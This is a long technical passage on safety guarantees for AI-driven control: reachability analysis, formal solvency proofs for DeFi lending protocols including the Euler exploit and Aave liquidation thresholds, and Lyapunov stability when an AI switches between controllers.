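The backward computation only sorts states into safe and unsafe. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* also computes by how much. It treats control as a game in which the controller tries to keep a safety margin large and the disturbance tries to make it small. Let m(x) be the present margin, such as the distance to the wall, and let M(k, x) be the smallest margin over the next k steps if both sides play as well as they can. M(0, x) equals m(x), and the rest follows from a rule that Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, state in this form:

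M(k + 1, x) = the smaller of m(x) and max over u, min over w, of M(k, f(x, u, w))

The maximum comes before the minimum because the controller moves first and the disturbance responds. For the car, M is the distance minus the entry in the table of rounds. At 20 m/s and 45 m from the wall, M falls from 27.5 m in round 1 to 5 m in round 4 and then stays there, so the car can stop with 5 m to spare. At the same speed and 30 m from the wall, M settles at −10 m, so the car would need 10 m more road to stop.

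In continuous time the rule becomes a partial differential equation, which Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, write with a function called the Hamiltonian:

H(x, p) = max over u, min over w, of p · f(x, u, w)

p is the gradient of the margin function, and H is the fastest rate at which the controller can raise the margin against the worst disturbance. For the car, the final margin is d − v²/10. Full braking is the best action and gives H = 0, which matches the result from Nagumo's condition. Solving the equation also yields a controller, because computing the maximum identifies the best action.

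In one standard test problem, an aircraft tries to avoid another that is chasing it. The pursuer is the disturbance, and the solution covers everything the pursuer can do within its turning limits, regardless of what its pilot intends.

### The cost of each extra variable

The classical way to solve the equation is to store the margin at every point of a grid, but the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Givens and colleagues used 81 points along each axis for the pursuit problem, which has three variables, for a total of 531,441 points. At the same resolution, six variables would need about 280 billion points, and a quadrotor's 13 would need about 6 × 10²⁴. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, put the practical limit of these methods at fewer than six variables. Their own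 work covers linear systems with convex limits, for which other ways of computing invariant sets scale much better, and their simulations include a chain of pendulums with ten variables.

In a car-following problem, if a state is safe, any state with a larger gap, a slower car behind or a faster car in front is also safe. Sonmez and colleagues use this structure to store one threshold for each column of the grid instead of a value for each cell. This removes one variable from the exponent, but the number of thresholds still grows exponentially with the number of remaining variables. The disturbance in their problem includes braking by the car in front, and the gap must never fall below the worst-case braking distance. With three variables and 10¹⁴ cells, the computation took about 8 seconds on one graphics card. A version with five variables and 10¹¹ cells took about 5 seconds, but its grid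 has only around 160 points along each axis, compared with more than 46,000 for three variables.

Neural networks can replace the grid. A network is trained on sampled states until its margin function roughly satisfies the equation, and researchers have used this approach on much larger systems. Givens and colleagues tested a quadrotor with 13 variables, *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) went up to 40 variables, and Feng and colleagues went up to 80. The 40- and 80-variable systems are easier than their size suggests. Each has one uncontrolled "publisher" and many "subscribers", so the equations separate into small pieces and an exact answer is available for comparison. Even so, the 80-variable network wrongly classified about 2% of the failing states as successful.

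Overestimating the margin is more dangerous than underestimating it. Samples are sparse in a space with many dimensions, and even a small overestimate near the boundary can make an unsafe state look safe. Lee and colleagues sample more heavily near the boundary and take the lower of two estimates of the margin. Training in earlier work penalised errors in both directions equally, but Givens and colleagues changed it so that the network tends to underestimate the margin. In a six-variable version of the pursuit problem, this cut the share of unsafe states classified as safe from 1.2% to 0.06%, but roughly doubled the share of safe states classified as unsafe, from about 0.3% to 0.65%.

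That is a good trade, but the new network still does not guarantee safety. Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of their modified equation never classifies an unsafe state as safe, but the trained network only approximates that solution. When the network served as a safety filter against a trained pursuer, the aircraft collided in 7.8% of runs, compared with 16% without a filter, even though every run started in a state from which the aircraft could have escaped.

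The checks that accompany these networks are mostly statistical. For a 13-variable quadrotor flying through a gate, Feng and colleagues certified 3.65% of the state space. The share is small partly because most random starting states lead to failure whatever the controller does. The certificate allows a violation rate of up to 1% among the states it covers, so it is statistical evidence rather than a proof. It also covers only a limited time, as each numbered round does in the car example. The approach can still make a poor controller much safer. In 50 simulated trials with a model racing car, the same team's filter prevented every collision, while the unfiltered controller collided in about half of its runs.

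### What an inner approximation loses

The largest control invariant set is often impractical to compute, so designers usually settle for an *inner approximation*, a smaller set that is still control invariant. Schoellig and colleagues note that barrier functions generally describe such a set. An inner approximation only restricts the controller more than necessary, whereas an outer approximation is larger than the true set and so contains states from which failure is unavoidable.

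For the car, a designer might plan for gentle braking of 3 m/s² and require a distance of v²/6 metres. The resulting set is control invariant, but at 20 m/s it requires 66.7 m instead of 40 m. A filter based on this set brakes the car earlier than necessary. It also provides no guarantee for a car that starts 50 m away at that speed, although that car could stop with 10 m to spare.

A smaller set inside a control invariant set isn't always control invariant itself. For example, "at least 40 m away and no faster than 20 m/s" lies entirely inside the car's largest control invariant set, but a car at 40 m and 20 m/s crosses the 40 m line immediately, however hard it brakes. A designer who shrinks a set to be cautious therefore has to check that the smaller set is still control invariant.

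In *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained networks to represent sets of safe state-action combinations for four small systems, including a unicycle and a robot arm, then shrank the sets until a solver could prove them invariant. The proven sets were 10% to 33% smaller than the trained ones, although some of the removed part may have been unsafe. With a standard network design, the sets were empty by the time the proof succeeded. An empty set is also invariant, so a designer who checks only whether the proof succeeded could miss that it protects no states.

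## Solvency bounds

The cash reserve had a fixed floor of 20, so one number separated good states from bad ones. A lender has no fixed floor, because every deposit changes what it owes and every price change alters what it owns. *Solvency* means that the value of a system's assets is at least the value of its obligations:

A(x) ≥ L(x)

Both sides of the inequality depend on the state x, so an action can break it by lowering the assets or raising the obligations. The reserve is the special case where L is always 20.

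### Assets, obligations and cash

A lending pool such as Aave's owes its depositors their deposits. Its assets are the tokens still in the pool plus whatever it can recover from borrowers. No court stands behind these loans, so a loan is worth no more than its collateral. The pool is solvent when

cash + Σ min(debtᵢ, collateralᵢ) ≥ deposits

where the sum runs over all borrowers. Suppose two borrowers owe 100 each, and their collateral is worth 200 and 60. Total collateral exceeds total debt by 60, but the first borrower can repay 100 and take all 200 back. The pool recovers 160 and loses 40. That loss is *bad debt*, the part of a debt that its collateral does not cover. Chaos Labs's *Optimal Liquidation Parameters, Conditional Value at Risk, and Equity Characterizations* also measures bad debt position by position, so one borrower's surplus never hides another's shortfall.

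*Liquidity* is the ability to pay what is due now. A pool can have either property without the other, as two pools that each owe 100 show:

| Cash | Recoverable loans | Solvent? | Able to pay out 20 today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | Yes | No |
| 50 | 40 | No | Yes |

In *Optimal risk-aware interest rates for decentralized lending protocols*, Baude, Challet and Muni Toke (2026) trained a neural network to manage a lending pool's liquidity by setting its interest rate. Higher rates attract deposits and discourage loans. Training penalises the network if the share of deposits on loan ends above a target. This penalty makes a cash shortage less likely but doesn't rule it out, and the objective has no term for bad debt.

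Bartoletti and Lipparini (2025), in *A theory of Lending Protocols in DeFi*, define an account's *health factor* as the value of its collateral divided by its debt, multiplied by a *liquidation threshold* below 1. When the factor falls below 1, anyone may liquidate the account by repaying part of the debt and taking collateral of the same value plus a bonus. With a threshold of 0.84, an account with collateral of 100 and debt of 90 has a health factor of 0.93, so it can be liquidated even though its collateral still covers the debt. If every account has a health factor of at least 1, every loan is backed by collateral worth more than the debt, and the pool is solvent as long as its accounting is correct.

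A protocol's books can overstate its assets. *No mechanism for debt write-off*, a Zellic audit finding about the lending protocol Suilend, gives an example. Two users deposit 50 units of token B each. A third puts up collateral worth $100 and borrows 50 B at $2 each. B then rises to $4, and a liquidator repays 25 B and takes all the collateral. The pool now holds 75 B and still counts the unpaid 25 B as an asset, so on paper it can cover the 100 B it owes. The first depositor to withdraw gets 50 B, which leaves only 25 B for the second. A proof that recorded assets cover deposits would have been correct here, but the second depositor would still have been 25 B short. Suilend later added a way to write off such debts, which spreads the loss among depositors but does not recover it.

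### A treasury that never quite reaches zero

Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theoretic Approach to Decentralized AI Economy Stabilization*, prove what they call "structural solvency" for an automated treasury. The treasury belongs to a network that sells AI computing and has its own token. When the token's price falls below its trend, the treasury buys tokens to support it. A feedback controller turns the price gap into a signal u, and the treasury spends

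J = T · γ · tanh(max(0, u))

T is the balance and γ is a cap between 0 and 1. The function tanh turns any positive signal into a number between 0 and 1, so the treasury always spends less than the fraction γ of its balance. By the theorem, the balance stays above zero forever, even if revenue stops. The one-line proof is that, without revenue, each step multiplies the balance by a positive number. The proof places no condition on u, so in form the guarantee covers every action and would hold even if an erratic neural network supplied the signal.

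The bound guarantees very little beyond a positive balance. If γ is above one half, the controller can spend half the balance at every step. After ten steps without revenue, (1/2)¹⁰ of the balance is left, or about 0.1%. A treasury of 1,000,000 falls to 31,250 after the fifth step, when it can no longer pay a bill of 50,000, and to 977 after the tenth. If this continues, the balance eventually falls below any fixed obligation, however small, so a positive balance doesn't ensure that the controller can pay what it owes.

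The paper itself contains such an obligation. Its second equation for the treasury subtracts a fixed operating cost C at each step and replaces any negative result with zero:

T' = max(0, T + R − J − C)

Here R is revenue. Cheng and colleagues added the cost because earlier models made treasuries look solvent when they could not cover basic expenses, but they left it out of the equation in their proof. Starting from 1,000, with costs of 10, no revenue and half the balance spent at each step, the treasury falls to 490, 235, 107.5, 43.75 and 11.9. At the sixth step it is about 4 short of covering its costs, and the equation records the balance as zero.

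The mechanism may still be good, but the simulation results are better evidence for it than the theorem is. Over 1,000 simulated runs of a falling market, the treasury shrank by 1.8% on average, compared with 12.4% under a fixed-rate buyback rule.

Let F be the amount the treasury owes. The theorem becomes useful if the controller spends a fraction λ of the surplus T − F instead of the whole balance. Without running costs, the next surplus is (1 − λ)(T − F) + R, which is never negative if the first one wasn't. For example, with a balance of 1,000, an obligation of 200, R = 0 and half the surplus spent each time, the balance falls to 600, 400 and 300 and approaches 200 without falling below it.

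Running costs are harder to handle because if revenue can stay at zero while costs continue, no spending rule keeps the treasury solvent forever, just as no balance was safe for the reserve when its revenue could be −1. A designer can instead promise solvency for a limited period. To cover 30 more steps at a cost of 10 each, the treasury must hold 300 out of the controller's reach and release 10 at each step.

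### Checking every function in every order

Unlike the treasury, which has one way to spend money, a lending protocol has many functions that move money, and anyone can call them in any order with any amounts. No test suite can try every sequence. A prover instead looks for an inductive invariant, so it has to check only that the invariant holds in the contract's starting state and that every single call preserves it.

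For each function, the prover starts from an arbitrary state in which the invariant holds and allows any caller and any inputs. It translates the code into logical formulas and uses a solver to search for a case in which the invariant fails after the function runs. *Harnessing SMT Solvers for Formally Verifying DeFi Protocols* (Sagiv, Hoenicke and colleagues) describes three possible results from the verification company Certora's prover: a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. An AI agent that calls the contract needs no separate treatment, because the proof covers any caller.

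The simplest example is a transfer between two accounts, which should leave the total of all balances unchanged. The code calculates the sender's and receiver's new balances, then stores both. The prover finds a case that a tester might never think to try, in which Alice, who has 20, sends 18 to herself. The code calculates her new balance as 2 as sender and 38 as receiver, and stores the 38 last, so the total rises by 18.

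A solvency proof must cover changes that come from outside the contract as well as the contract's own functions. In *Formally Verifying the World's Most Popular Smart Contract*, Tong studied WETH, a contract that accepts the currency ether and issues one token for each unit. The ether is its asset and the tokens are its obligations. Tong first tried to prove that the two are always equal, but the solver found a counterexample. On Ethereum, a program that deleted itself could send its remaining ether to any address, so WETH could receive ether without issuing tokens. This surplus is harmless because solvency requires only that the tokens never exceed the ether, and the solver proved that they never do. Tong then had to prove separately that a holder can always withdraw, since having enough ether in the contract does not guarantee that the withdrawal function works.

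Timeouts are common because financial code multiplies and divides large numbers, which solvers handle badly. Engineers can replace a difficult function with a short list of its properties, such as "a larger input gives a larger output", and prove separately that the function has them. For one exchange contract, Sagiv and colleagues' solver timed out after settling 6% of the cases. With the replacements, it finished in 36 minutes.

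### The function that skipped the check

Euler, a lending protocol on Ethereum, lost about $197 million in March 2023 because one function lacked a health check. According to Stephens, who runs the auditing firm Veridise, Euler's other fund-moving functions ended with this check, which cancelled the transaction if it would leave the account unhealthy. The function without it, donateToReserves, let users give some of their collateral to the protocol while their debt stayed the same.

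Giving money away could be profitable because of two other rules. Users could borrow up to 95% of the value of their deposits, and the discount for liquidators grew to as much as 20% as an account's health fell. Suppose an attacker's account has collateral of 100 and a debt of 95, and donates 25, leaving collateral of 75. A second account, which the attacker also owns, repays 60 of the debt and takes the 75 at a 20% discount. The attacker abandons the first account, which still owes 35 and has no collateral. The attacker's stake has grown from 5 to 15. The protocol has gained 25 in reserves but has 35 in bad debt, a net loss of 10.

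Euler Finance says the function was part of a fix for a smaller bug. The auditor that reviewed it also insured the protocol, so it had money at stake, but it still missed the problem. Euler says the omission was easy to overlook because no ordinary user would want to make their own account unhealthy. A guarantee over every action is supposed to avoid relying on what a sensible user would do. The attacker later returned assets worth about $240 million, more than the original loss because the price of ether had risen.

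Stephens says a tool that looks for balance-changing functions without a health check flags only donateToReserves in that contract. Working out whether anyone could profit from the missing check was much harder, because the answer depended on the borrowing and liquidation rules. A prover doesn't need that answer, because any call that makes a healthy account unhealthy is a counterexample, whether or not anyone profits from it.

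Certora's *The Holy Grail* reports a proof of such a property for the vaults in Euler's second version. Sagiv and colleagues quote a press report in which Euler's side describes it as a proof that accounts "stay healthy under all conditions" and says it would have prevented the 2023 attack. But Euler Finance's *Securing Euler* words the property differently, saying that a user's health should not change unless their balances or the prices of their assets do. The donation did change the attacker's balance, so proving that version would not have ruled out the attack. Euler's claim that the proof would have prevented the attack is right only if the proved property is that no operation makes a healthy account unhealthy.

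Neither version helps if the health check reads a wrong price. Stephens cites Cream Finance, which lost about $130 million in 2021 after an attacker manipulated a price and doubled the apparent value of some collateral. Euler Finance lists price feeds, liquidity and governance among the risks that remain after its own proofs.

### The Suilend verification

Certora's *The Most Comprehensive Formal Verification On Sui* (2026) applies these methods to Suilend, the protocol in Zellic's example. Depositors receive shares in a pool. Certora proved that the value of a share, measured in deposited tokens, never falls below 1, that no user action reduces this value, and that the recorded balance of available tokens never exceeds what the pool holds. It also proved that a healthy account stays healthy after any user operation, provided that prices and accrued interest have not changed in the meantime.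 Finally, it proved that liquidation always improves the account's ratio of debt to collateral and always earns the liquidator a profit.

The work uncovered four faults, none of which put funds at immediate risk:

| Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Two successive roundings when issuing shares | New depositors received slightly more than they had paid for |
| Running totals that used rounded sums | An account could pass the health check after borrowing and fail it at the next full calculation |
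| Very small loans with a dollar value that rounded to zero | Borrowers could skip the collateral check |
| A liquidation bonus too large for the account | Liquidation left the account worse off |

Rounding down can favour the user when the rounded number is a divisor. Suppose a share is worth 1.019 and the code rounds this down to 1.01. A deposit of 1,000 then buys 990 shares, which are worth 1,008.8. Real contracts keep many more digits, so each gain is tiny, but every deposit takes a little from the existing holders.

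The condition about prices and interest matters more than any of these faults. A lending protocol's price is a disturbance, and Certora's health proof assumes it stays constant. The proof shows that users cannot make the protocol insolvent through the code alone, but a price crash still can. The share-value property of Kamino, another lending protocol, likewise covers any sequence of user actions (deposits, withdrawals, loans, repayments and liquidations).

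A proof also covers only the properties that someone has written down. Certora specified and verified the protocol Jupiter Lend between September and December 2025. A separate Certora report on it lists liquidations that fail when withdrawal limits are reached and a unit mismatch that causes "Solvency Drift". Code4rena's *Jupiter Lend* (2026), the report on a public bug-finding contest, then listed three more medium-severity faults. Two could lead to insolvency, one of them by blocking liquidations during a market crash, and the third could create a reserve deficit.

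### When liquidation makes a position worse

Suilend's liquidation fault comes from simple arithmetic. Let B be the debt, C the value of the collateral and i the bonus. The *loan-to-value ratio*, or LTV, is B/C. A liquidator who repays r takes collateral worth (1 + i)r, so the new ratio is

(B − r) / (C − (1 + i)r)

As long as some collateral remains, this is higher than B/C when C(B − r) > B(C − (1 + i)r). Cancelling BC from both sides and dividing by r leaves B(1 + i) > C, which is the same as

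LTV > 1/(1 + i)

The limit does not depend on the size of the repayment, so smaller steps do not help. With a 10% bonus, the limit is a debt-to-collateral ratio of 90.9%. If a position has 85 of debt and 100 of collateral, a repayment of 10 leaves 75 of debt and 89 of collateral, and the ratio improves from 85% to 84.3%. If the debt is 95 instead, the same repayment leaves 85 against 89, and the ratio worsens from 95% to 95.5%. If liquidators continue until no collateral is left, the 100 of collateral pays off only 90.9 of the debt, and the lender loses 4.1 on a loan that started with more collateral than debt.

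Warmuz, Chaudhary and Pinna (2022), in *Toxic Liquidation Spirals*, derived this limit after Aave took a loss of this kind in November 2022. A trader had borrowed nearly $40 million of the token CRV, whose price rose 75% in a day. Aave paid liquidators a 4.5% bonus, which puts the limit at 95.7%. Once the trader's ratio passed it, each liquidation pushed the ratio higher, and Aave ended with $1.78 million of bad debt. Warmuz and colleagues blame the liquidation rules and not the price. That goes too far, because the price rise carried the position to the limit, but the rules did turn a loan with enough collateral into one without enough.

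Their remedy is to cap the bonus at slightly less than 1/LTV − 1. At an LTV of 95/100, the cap is about 5.3%. They simulated 20,000 price paths for the day after the trader's position crossed the limit. Under the existing rules, about 85% ended in bad debt, with an average loss of $820,000 in those cases. With the remedies they tested, only about 19% did, because waiting usually gives the price time to recover. When the price doesn't recover, waiting increases the loss, and the average loss in the bad-debt cases rose to $1.4 million.

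Suilend had the same flaw more than three years after that paper, and its developers fixed it the same way, by capping the bonus based on the current LTV. The cap reaches zero when the debt equals the collateral. A liquidator then gets back only what it paid, at the protocol's price, with nothing for transaction fees or the risk of selling at a lower price. Once the debt exceeds the collateral, even a liquidation without a bonus raises the LTV. For example, repaying 10 changes it from 105/100 to 95/90. Certora's property that liquidation always improves a position can therefore hold only while the collateral covers the debt, unless liquidators accept a loss.

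A bonus that varies with health does not necessarily remove the problem. According to Chaos Labs, the bonus in Aave's fourth version grows from a minimum to a maximum as health falls, whereas the cap shrinks the bonus.

Selling the seized collateral can also lower its price, which reduces the value of what remains. McFarlane (2025), in *Toxicity Bounds for Dynamic Liquidation Incentives*, calculates this effect when liquidators sell through an automated exchange and the protocol values the remaining collateral at the new price. The limit becomes 1/((1 + i)λ), where λ = 1 + 2C/y and y is the exchange's stock of the token that the borrower owes. If that stock is worth 20 times the collateral, λ is 1.1, and a 10% bonus gives a limit of 82.6% instead of 90.9%, so liquidation worsens the 85/100 position too.

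### How far a price can fall before Aave loses money

The proofs about code assume fixed prices, so proving solvency also requires a bound on how far a price can move before anyone reacts. *Formal Verification of Aave V3 Liquidation Boundaries*, a 2026 post on Aave's governance forum, uses a solver to find how far a token's price must fall within a single block (the batch in which a blockchain processes transactions) before bad debt becomes possible. For WETH on Aave's Arbitrum market, the threshold is a drop of about 15% if a liquidator acts and about 20% if nobody does.

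The liquidation limit explains both numbers. If the price falls by a fraction d, an LTV of ℓ becomes ℓ/(1 − d). With a liquidator, bad debt becomes possible when this exceeds 1/(1 + i), or

d > 1 − ℓ(1 + i)

Without a liquidator, bad debt appears when the debt exceeds the collateral, at d > 1 − ℓ. The post assumes an LTV of 80%, the most a new borrower can take out, and a bonus of 5%. The formulas give limits of 16% with a liquidator and 20% without one. The solver's figure for the first is slightly lower because of its limited precision and the small variations it allows in market size. Between the two limits, liquidation does harm because the collateral still covers the debt but not the bonus as well.

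The post estimates the worst historical fall in one block at about 12%, and concludes that Aave has a margin of three to four percentage points. But 80% is not the highest LTV a position can have. Liquidation starts only at 84%, and a position that began at 80% can drift up to that level as interest accrues or its collateral loses value. The same formulas give much less room there:

| LTV before the fall | Bad debt possible with a liquidator | Bad debt possible without one |
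|---|---|---|
| 60% | 37.0% | 40% |
| 80% | 16.0% | 20% |
| 84% | 11.8% | 16% |

At 84%, no margin remains over the estimated 12% fall. How much this matters depends on how many borrowers are near the limit. Chiu and Danisman (2026), in *DeFi Lending*, found that many Aave users borrow against their collateral, use the loan to buy more, and borrow again, so high ratios are at least plausible.

The thresholds mark where losses can begin, not how large they are. In the solver's counterexample, a 16% price fall leaves bad debt of $27,569 on loans of $142 million. The model treats each market separately, assumes that a liquidator is either fully present or absent, and ignores price falls spread over several blocks, during which liquidations could push the price down further or new buyers could steady it. It does not cover collateral that loses its backing, the problem behind the rsETH loss of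 April 2026.

The post's reassuring figures for other tokens are less reliable. It puts the threshold for WBTC, a token that tracks bitcoin, at 82.9%, apparently because users have borrowed only 10% of the WBTC in the pool. But someone who offers WBTC as collateral usually borrows something else, so that share does not measure how much debt the collateral supports. With the post's 78% liquidation threshold for WBTC and a 5% bonus, the formula gives 18.1%.

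Slower falls have cost Aave little. The post cites about $500,000 of bad debt from the October 2025 crash, when ether fell by about 20% in a day and liquidators handled $180 million of loans. Chaos Labs (2026) counted only $30,000 of new deficit in a week when major tokens fell by 10% to 20%. Liquidators had time to act in both cases, so these results are consistent with the thresholds but do not test them.

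Reducing the bonus from 5% to 3% would raise the 16% limit to 17.6%, but it would also give liquidators less reason to act. To study this trade-off, Chaos Labs simulates thousands of price movements and the cost of selling collateral, then picks the bonus with the best average result for the protocol. A bonus with a good average result can still lead to rare failures, and the worst-case formula doesn't account for the chance that liquidators may not act. A designer could use the formula to rule out dangerous settings and the simulation to choose among the rest.

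That division of work suits an AI component that sets a lending market's parameters. To survive a sudden fall of d, every position below the liquidation threshold ℓ* must stay within the limit afterwards, which requires

ℓ*(1 + i) ≤ 1 − d

For a 12% fall, the right side is 0.88. A threshold of 80% allows a bonus of up to 10%, and a threshold of 83.8% allows 5%. WETH's current values, 84% and 5%, give 0.882 and narrowly fail. An interface that accepts any threshold up to 84% and any bonus up to 10% would also accept both maximums at once, and a fall of 7.6% could then cause bad debt. As with Aave's exchange-rate cap, separate limits on each value or on how fast it changes cannot express the rule, so the interface has to check both values together. It also has to account for existing borrowers, because a sudden cut in the threshold would satisfy the inequality but expose some of them to liquidation.

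## Lyapunov stability when the AI chooses among controllers

When an AI component chooses among controllers, as it does with the quadcopter's gains, switching between them can make the machine swing further and further out, even if each controller would bring it to rest when acting alone. Checking each controller separately can miss this problem, just as checking lending parameters one at a time can miss harmful pairs of values.

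### Three kinds of stability

Let r be the distance from the starting state to the operating point, and d the distance now. Schoellig and colleagues define each kind of stability as a bound on the distance after k steps, and pair it with a condition on a Lyapunov function V:

| Property | Distance after k steps is at most | V changes in one step by at most |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | γ(r) | 0 |
| Asymptotically stable | β(r, k) | −α(d) |
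| Input-to-state stable | β(r, k) + γ(largest disturbance so far) | −α(d) + σ(size of w) |

The functions α, γ and σ are zero at zero and strictly increasing. The function β has the same properties in r and shrinks to zero as k grows. An asymptotically stable system therefore converges to the operating point, while an input-to-state stable one converges to within a distance that depends on the size of the disturbance. V must lie between two increasing functions of d, so a small V means a small distance.

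The one-neuron policy for the cash reserve is input-to-state stable around its operating point of 72. Above a balance of 40, it still cuts the distance from 72 by an eighth each day, but varying revenue can add as much as 2 to that distance. If the balance starts at distance r, its distance after k days is at most (7/8)^k r + 16, because 2 + 2(7/8) + 2(7/8)² + … sums to 16. A balance that starts between 40 and 104 therefore ends up between about 56 and 88.

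Asymptotic stability requires that a state starting near the operating point stays near it and converges to it. A state that converges could still start very close to the operating point and move far away before it returns. Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, found that an earlier proof about switching systems had shown only convergence.

### Stability without safety, and safety without stability

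Consider a machine with two state variables that should both be zero. Its first controller makes the state move according to dx/dt = A₁x, where

A₁ = [[−0.1, 1], [−10, −0.1]]

The state spirals around zero about once every two seconds, and the spiral shrinks by about 10% a second. Zero is asymptotically stable because the function V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂² falls at the rate 0.2V₁. But the spiral is tall and narrow, so a state that starts at (1, 0) reaches (0, −3.01) after a quarter turn. If x₂ must stay between −2 and 2, this stable controller breaks the limit within half a second.

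V₁ can also be used to find safe starting states, because the state cannot leave a region of the form V₁ ≤ c. The largest such region inside the limits on x₂ has c = 4, and the point (1, 0) lies outside it because V₁ is 10 there.

The cash reserve can be safe without being stable. Suppose revenue is 4 a day, and the AI component pays nothing for 20 days, then pays 10 a day until the limit of x − 18 stops it, and repeats this cycle. The balance never falls below the floor, but it keeps swinging between roughly 20 and 100 instead of settling.

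### How two stable controllers make an unstable system

Give the machine a second controller with the roles of the two variables exchanged:

A₂ = [[−0.1, 10], [−1, −0.1]]

This controller is just as stable as the first, but its spiral is wide and flat. Suppose the AI component starts with the first controller and switches every quarter turn, or about every half second:

| Quarter turns completed | Controller just used | State |
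|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | (1, 0) |
| 1 | First | (0, −3.01) |
| 2 | Second | (−9.05, 0) |
| 3 | First | (0, 27.2) |
| 4 | Second | (82, 0) |

Each controller moves the state from the short axis of its ellipse to the long axis, and the AI component switches controllers just before the state would move back toward the center. Each quarter turn multiplies the state's distance from the center by about 3 (√10, less 5% for damping). If the AI component uses the controllers in the opposite order, each quarter turn multiplies the distance by about 0.3.

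The proof for the first controller holds while that controller is active. V₁ falls from 10 to 9.05 in the first quarter turn, then rises to 820 while the second controller is active. TalTech's *Lecture6 Stability of Hybrid Systems* uses the same pair with every entry ten times larger, under the heading "Stable + Stable = Unstable".

Conversely, suitable switching can sometimes stabilise a set of controllers that are all unstable, as Shorten, Wirth and colleagues (2007) note in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*. They also review results showing that deciding whether a switched system is stable is computationally intractable in general, and in some forms undecidable. Designers therefore look for sufficient conditions that are easy to check.

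### One Lyapunov function for every controller

The most useful condition is a single function that decreases under every controller. For V = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix that makes V positive everywhere except at zero, the rate of change under controller i is xᵀ(AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ)x. The condition is

AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ ≤ −Q for every i

where Q is another such matrix and ≤ compares the values of xᵀMx at every x. V then falls at least as fast as xᵀQx whichever controller is active. A switch changes the controller but not the state, so V does not jump. The AI component can therefore switch at any time and in any order.

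No P can satisfy this for the pair above, since some switching orders make the state grow. Increasing the damping by replacing each −0.1 with −5 lets the identity matrix work as P, which makes V the squared distance from zero. AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ then has eigenvalues −1 and −19 for both controllers, so Q can also be the identity. The squared distance shrinks by at least a factor of e every second under any switching.

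The condition is linear in P, so standard optimisation software can search for a solution, but a failed search doesn't show that the switching is dangerous. According to *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023), a common Lyapunov function exists exactly when the system is asymptotically stable under arbitrary switching, but it need not have the form xᵀPx. For linear controllers, *Stability of Switched Linear Systems under Dwell Time Switching* (2014) notes that functions made of several quadratic pieces are always enough. With damping of 4, for example, no single P works for the pair, but every switching order still brings the state to zero because the worst order adds growth of only about 2.9 per second.

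### The ellipsoid that a bounded disturbance cannot push the state out of

With a disturbance, the machine follows dx/dt = Aᵢx + Bw, where the size of w is at most w̄. The disturbance adds a term to the rate of change of V:

dV/dt ≤ −q|x|² + 2‖PB‖ |x| w̄

Here q is the smallest eigenvalue of Q, and ‖PB‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix PB can stretch a vector. The right side is zero or negative whenever |x| is at least 2‖PB‖w̄/q, so V cannot rise when the state is at least that far from the origin. The remaining task is to choose a region whose whole boundary is at least that far out.

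The region V ≤ ρ is an ellipsoid. Every point on its boundary has |x| of at least √(ρ/p), where p is the largest eigenvalue of P. The ellipsoid is therefore forward invariant under every switching order if

ρ ≥ p(2‖PB‖w̄/q)²

The ellipsoid must also fit inside the state limits. It reaches √(ρ(P⁻¹)ⱼⱼ) along axis j, so ρ must be small enough to keep each of these distances within its limit. The conditions that Tsai and colleagues use for the quadcopter contain a free constant, and the best choice of it gives the same lower bound on ρ.

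For the heavily damped pair, let B be the identity and w̄ be 0.2. Then p, q and ‖PB‖ are all 1, so ρ must be at least 0.16, which gives a circle of radius 0.4. If both state variables must stay between −1 and 1, any circle with a radius from 0.4 to 1 works. If w̄ exceeds 0.5, any circle large enough to hold the state extends past those limits.

An ellipsoid can also be a poor fit for the set of states that are actually safe. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) call this a "shape mismatch" in *The Lyapunov Neural Network* and train a network to represent a Lyapunov function whose regions have more flexible shapes. Their method covers one fixed policy, so it does not by itself allow free switching.

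### Limiting how often the AI may switch

If no common function is available, a designer can require each controller to stay active for a minimum time, called the *dwell time*. For the original pair, V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂² does for the second controller what V₁ does for the first. Neither function is ever more than ten times the other. Changing from one function to the other at a switch can therefore cost a factor of 10, while a stay of τ seconds gains a factor of e^(−0.2τ). The gain outweighs the cost if

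τ > ln(10)/0.2 ≈ 11.5 seconds

The rule is sufficient but not necessary, though for this pair it is almost exact. Switching every 11.42 seconds, after 23 quarter turns, still makes the state grow by about 0.9% at each switch. Some shorter intervals are stable, such as switching exactly every half turn, because each controller returns the state to the opposite side at 90% of its previous distance. But a dwell-time guarantee has to cover every stay longer than the minimum, and a minimum of half a turn would permit stays of three quarter turns, each of which multiplies the distance by up to 2.7.

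*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the general dwell-time threshold as (ln ν)/γ, where ν is the growth factor at a switch and γ is the decay rate between switches. For its simulated system, the formula gives a threshold of 1.30 seconds, and instability began at a dwell time of about 1.2 seconds. Delay raises the threshold by lowering the effective decay rate. A delay that halved the decay rate in the example would double the required dwell time to 23 seconds, and no dwell time would be long enough if the delay removed the decay altogether.

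Hespanha and Morse's *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* shows that switching only needs to be slow on average, so the AI component may make a few quick switches if it then waits. The system remains stable, but the state may exceed its limits. Three quick switches are enough to produce the growth to 82 in the table. A designer also can't assume that the old minimum time between switches will work as the new average, because Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025) give a counterexample in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*.

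A learning algorithm that rarely switches controllers still needs an enforced minimum time between switches. In *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026), an algorithm shifts probability towards controllers that have performed well and resamples its choice as seldom as it can. It could still switch twice in quick succession, so a separate filter keeps each controller in use for a fixed minimum number of steps. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) sets the minimum for each switch based on which controllers the system is leaving and entering.

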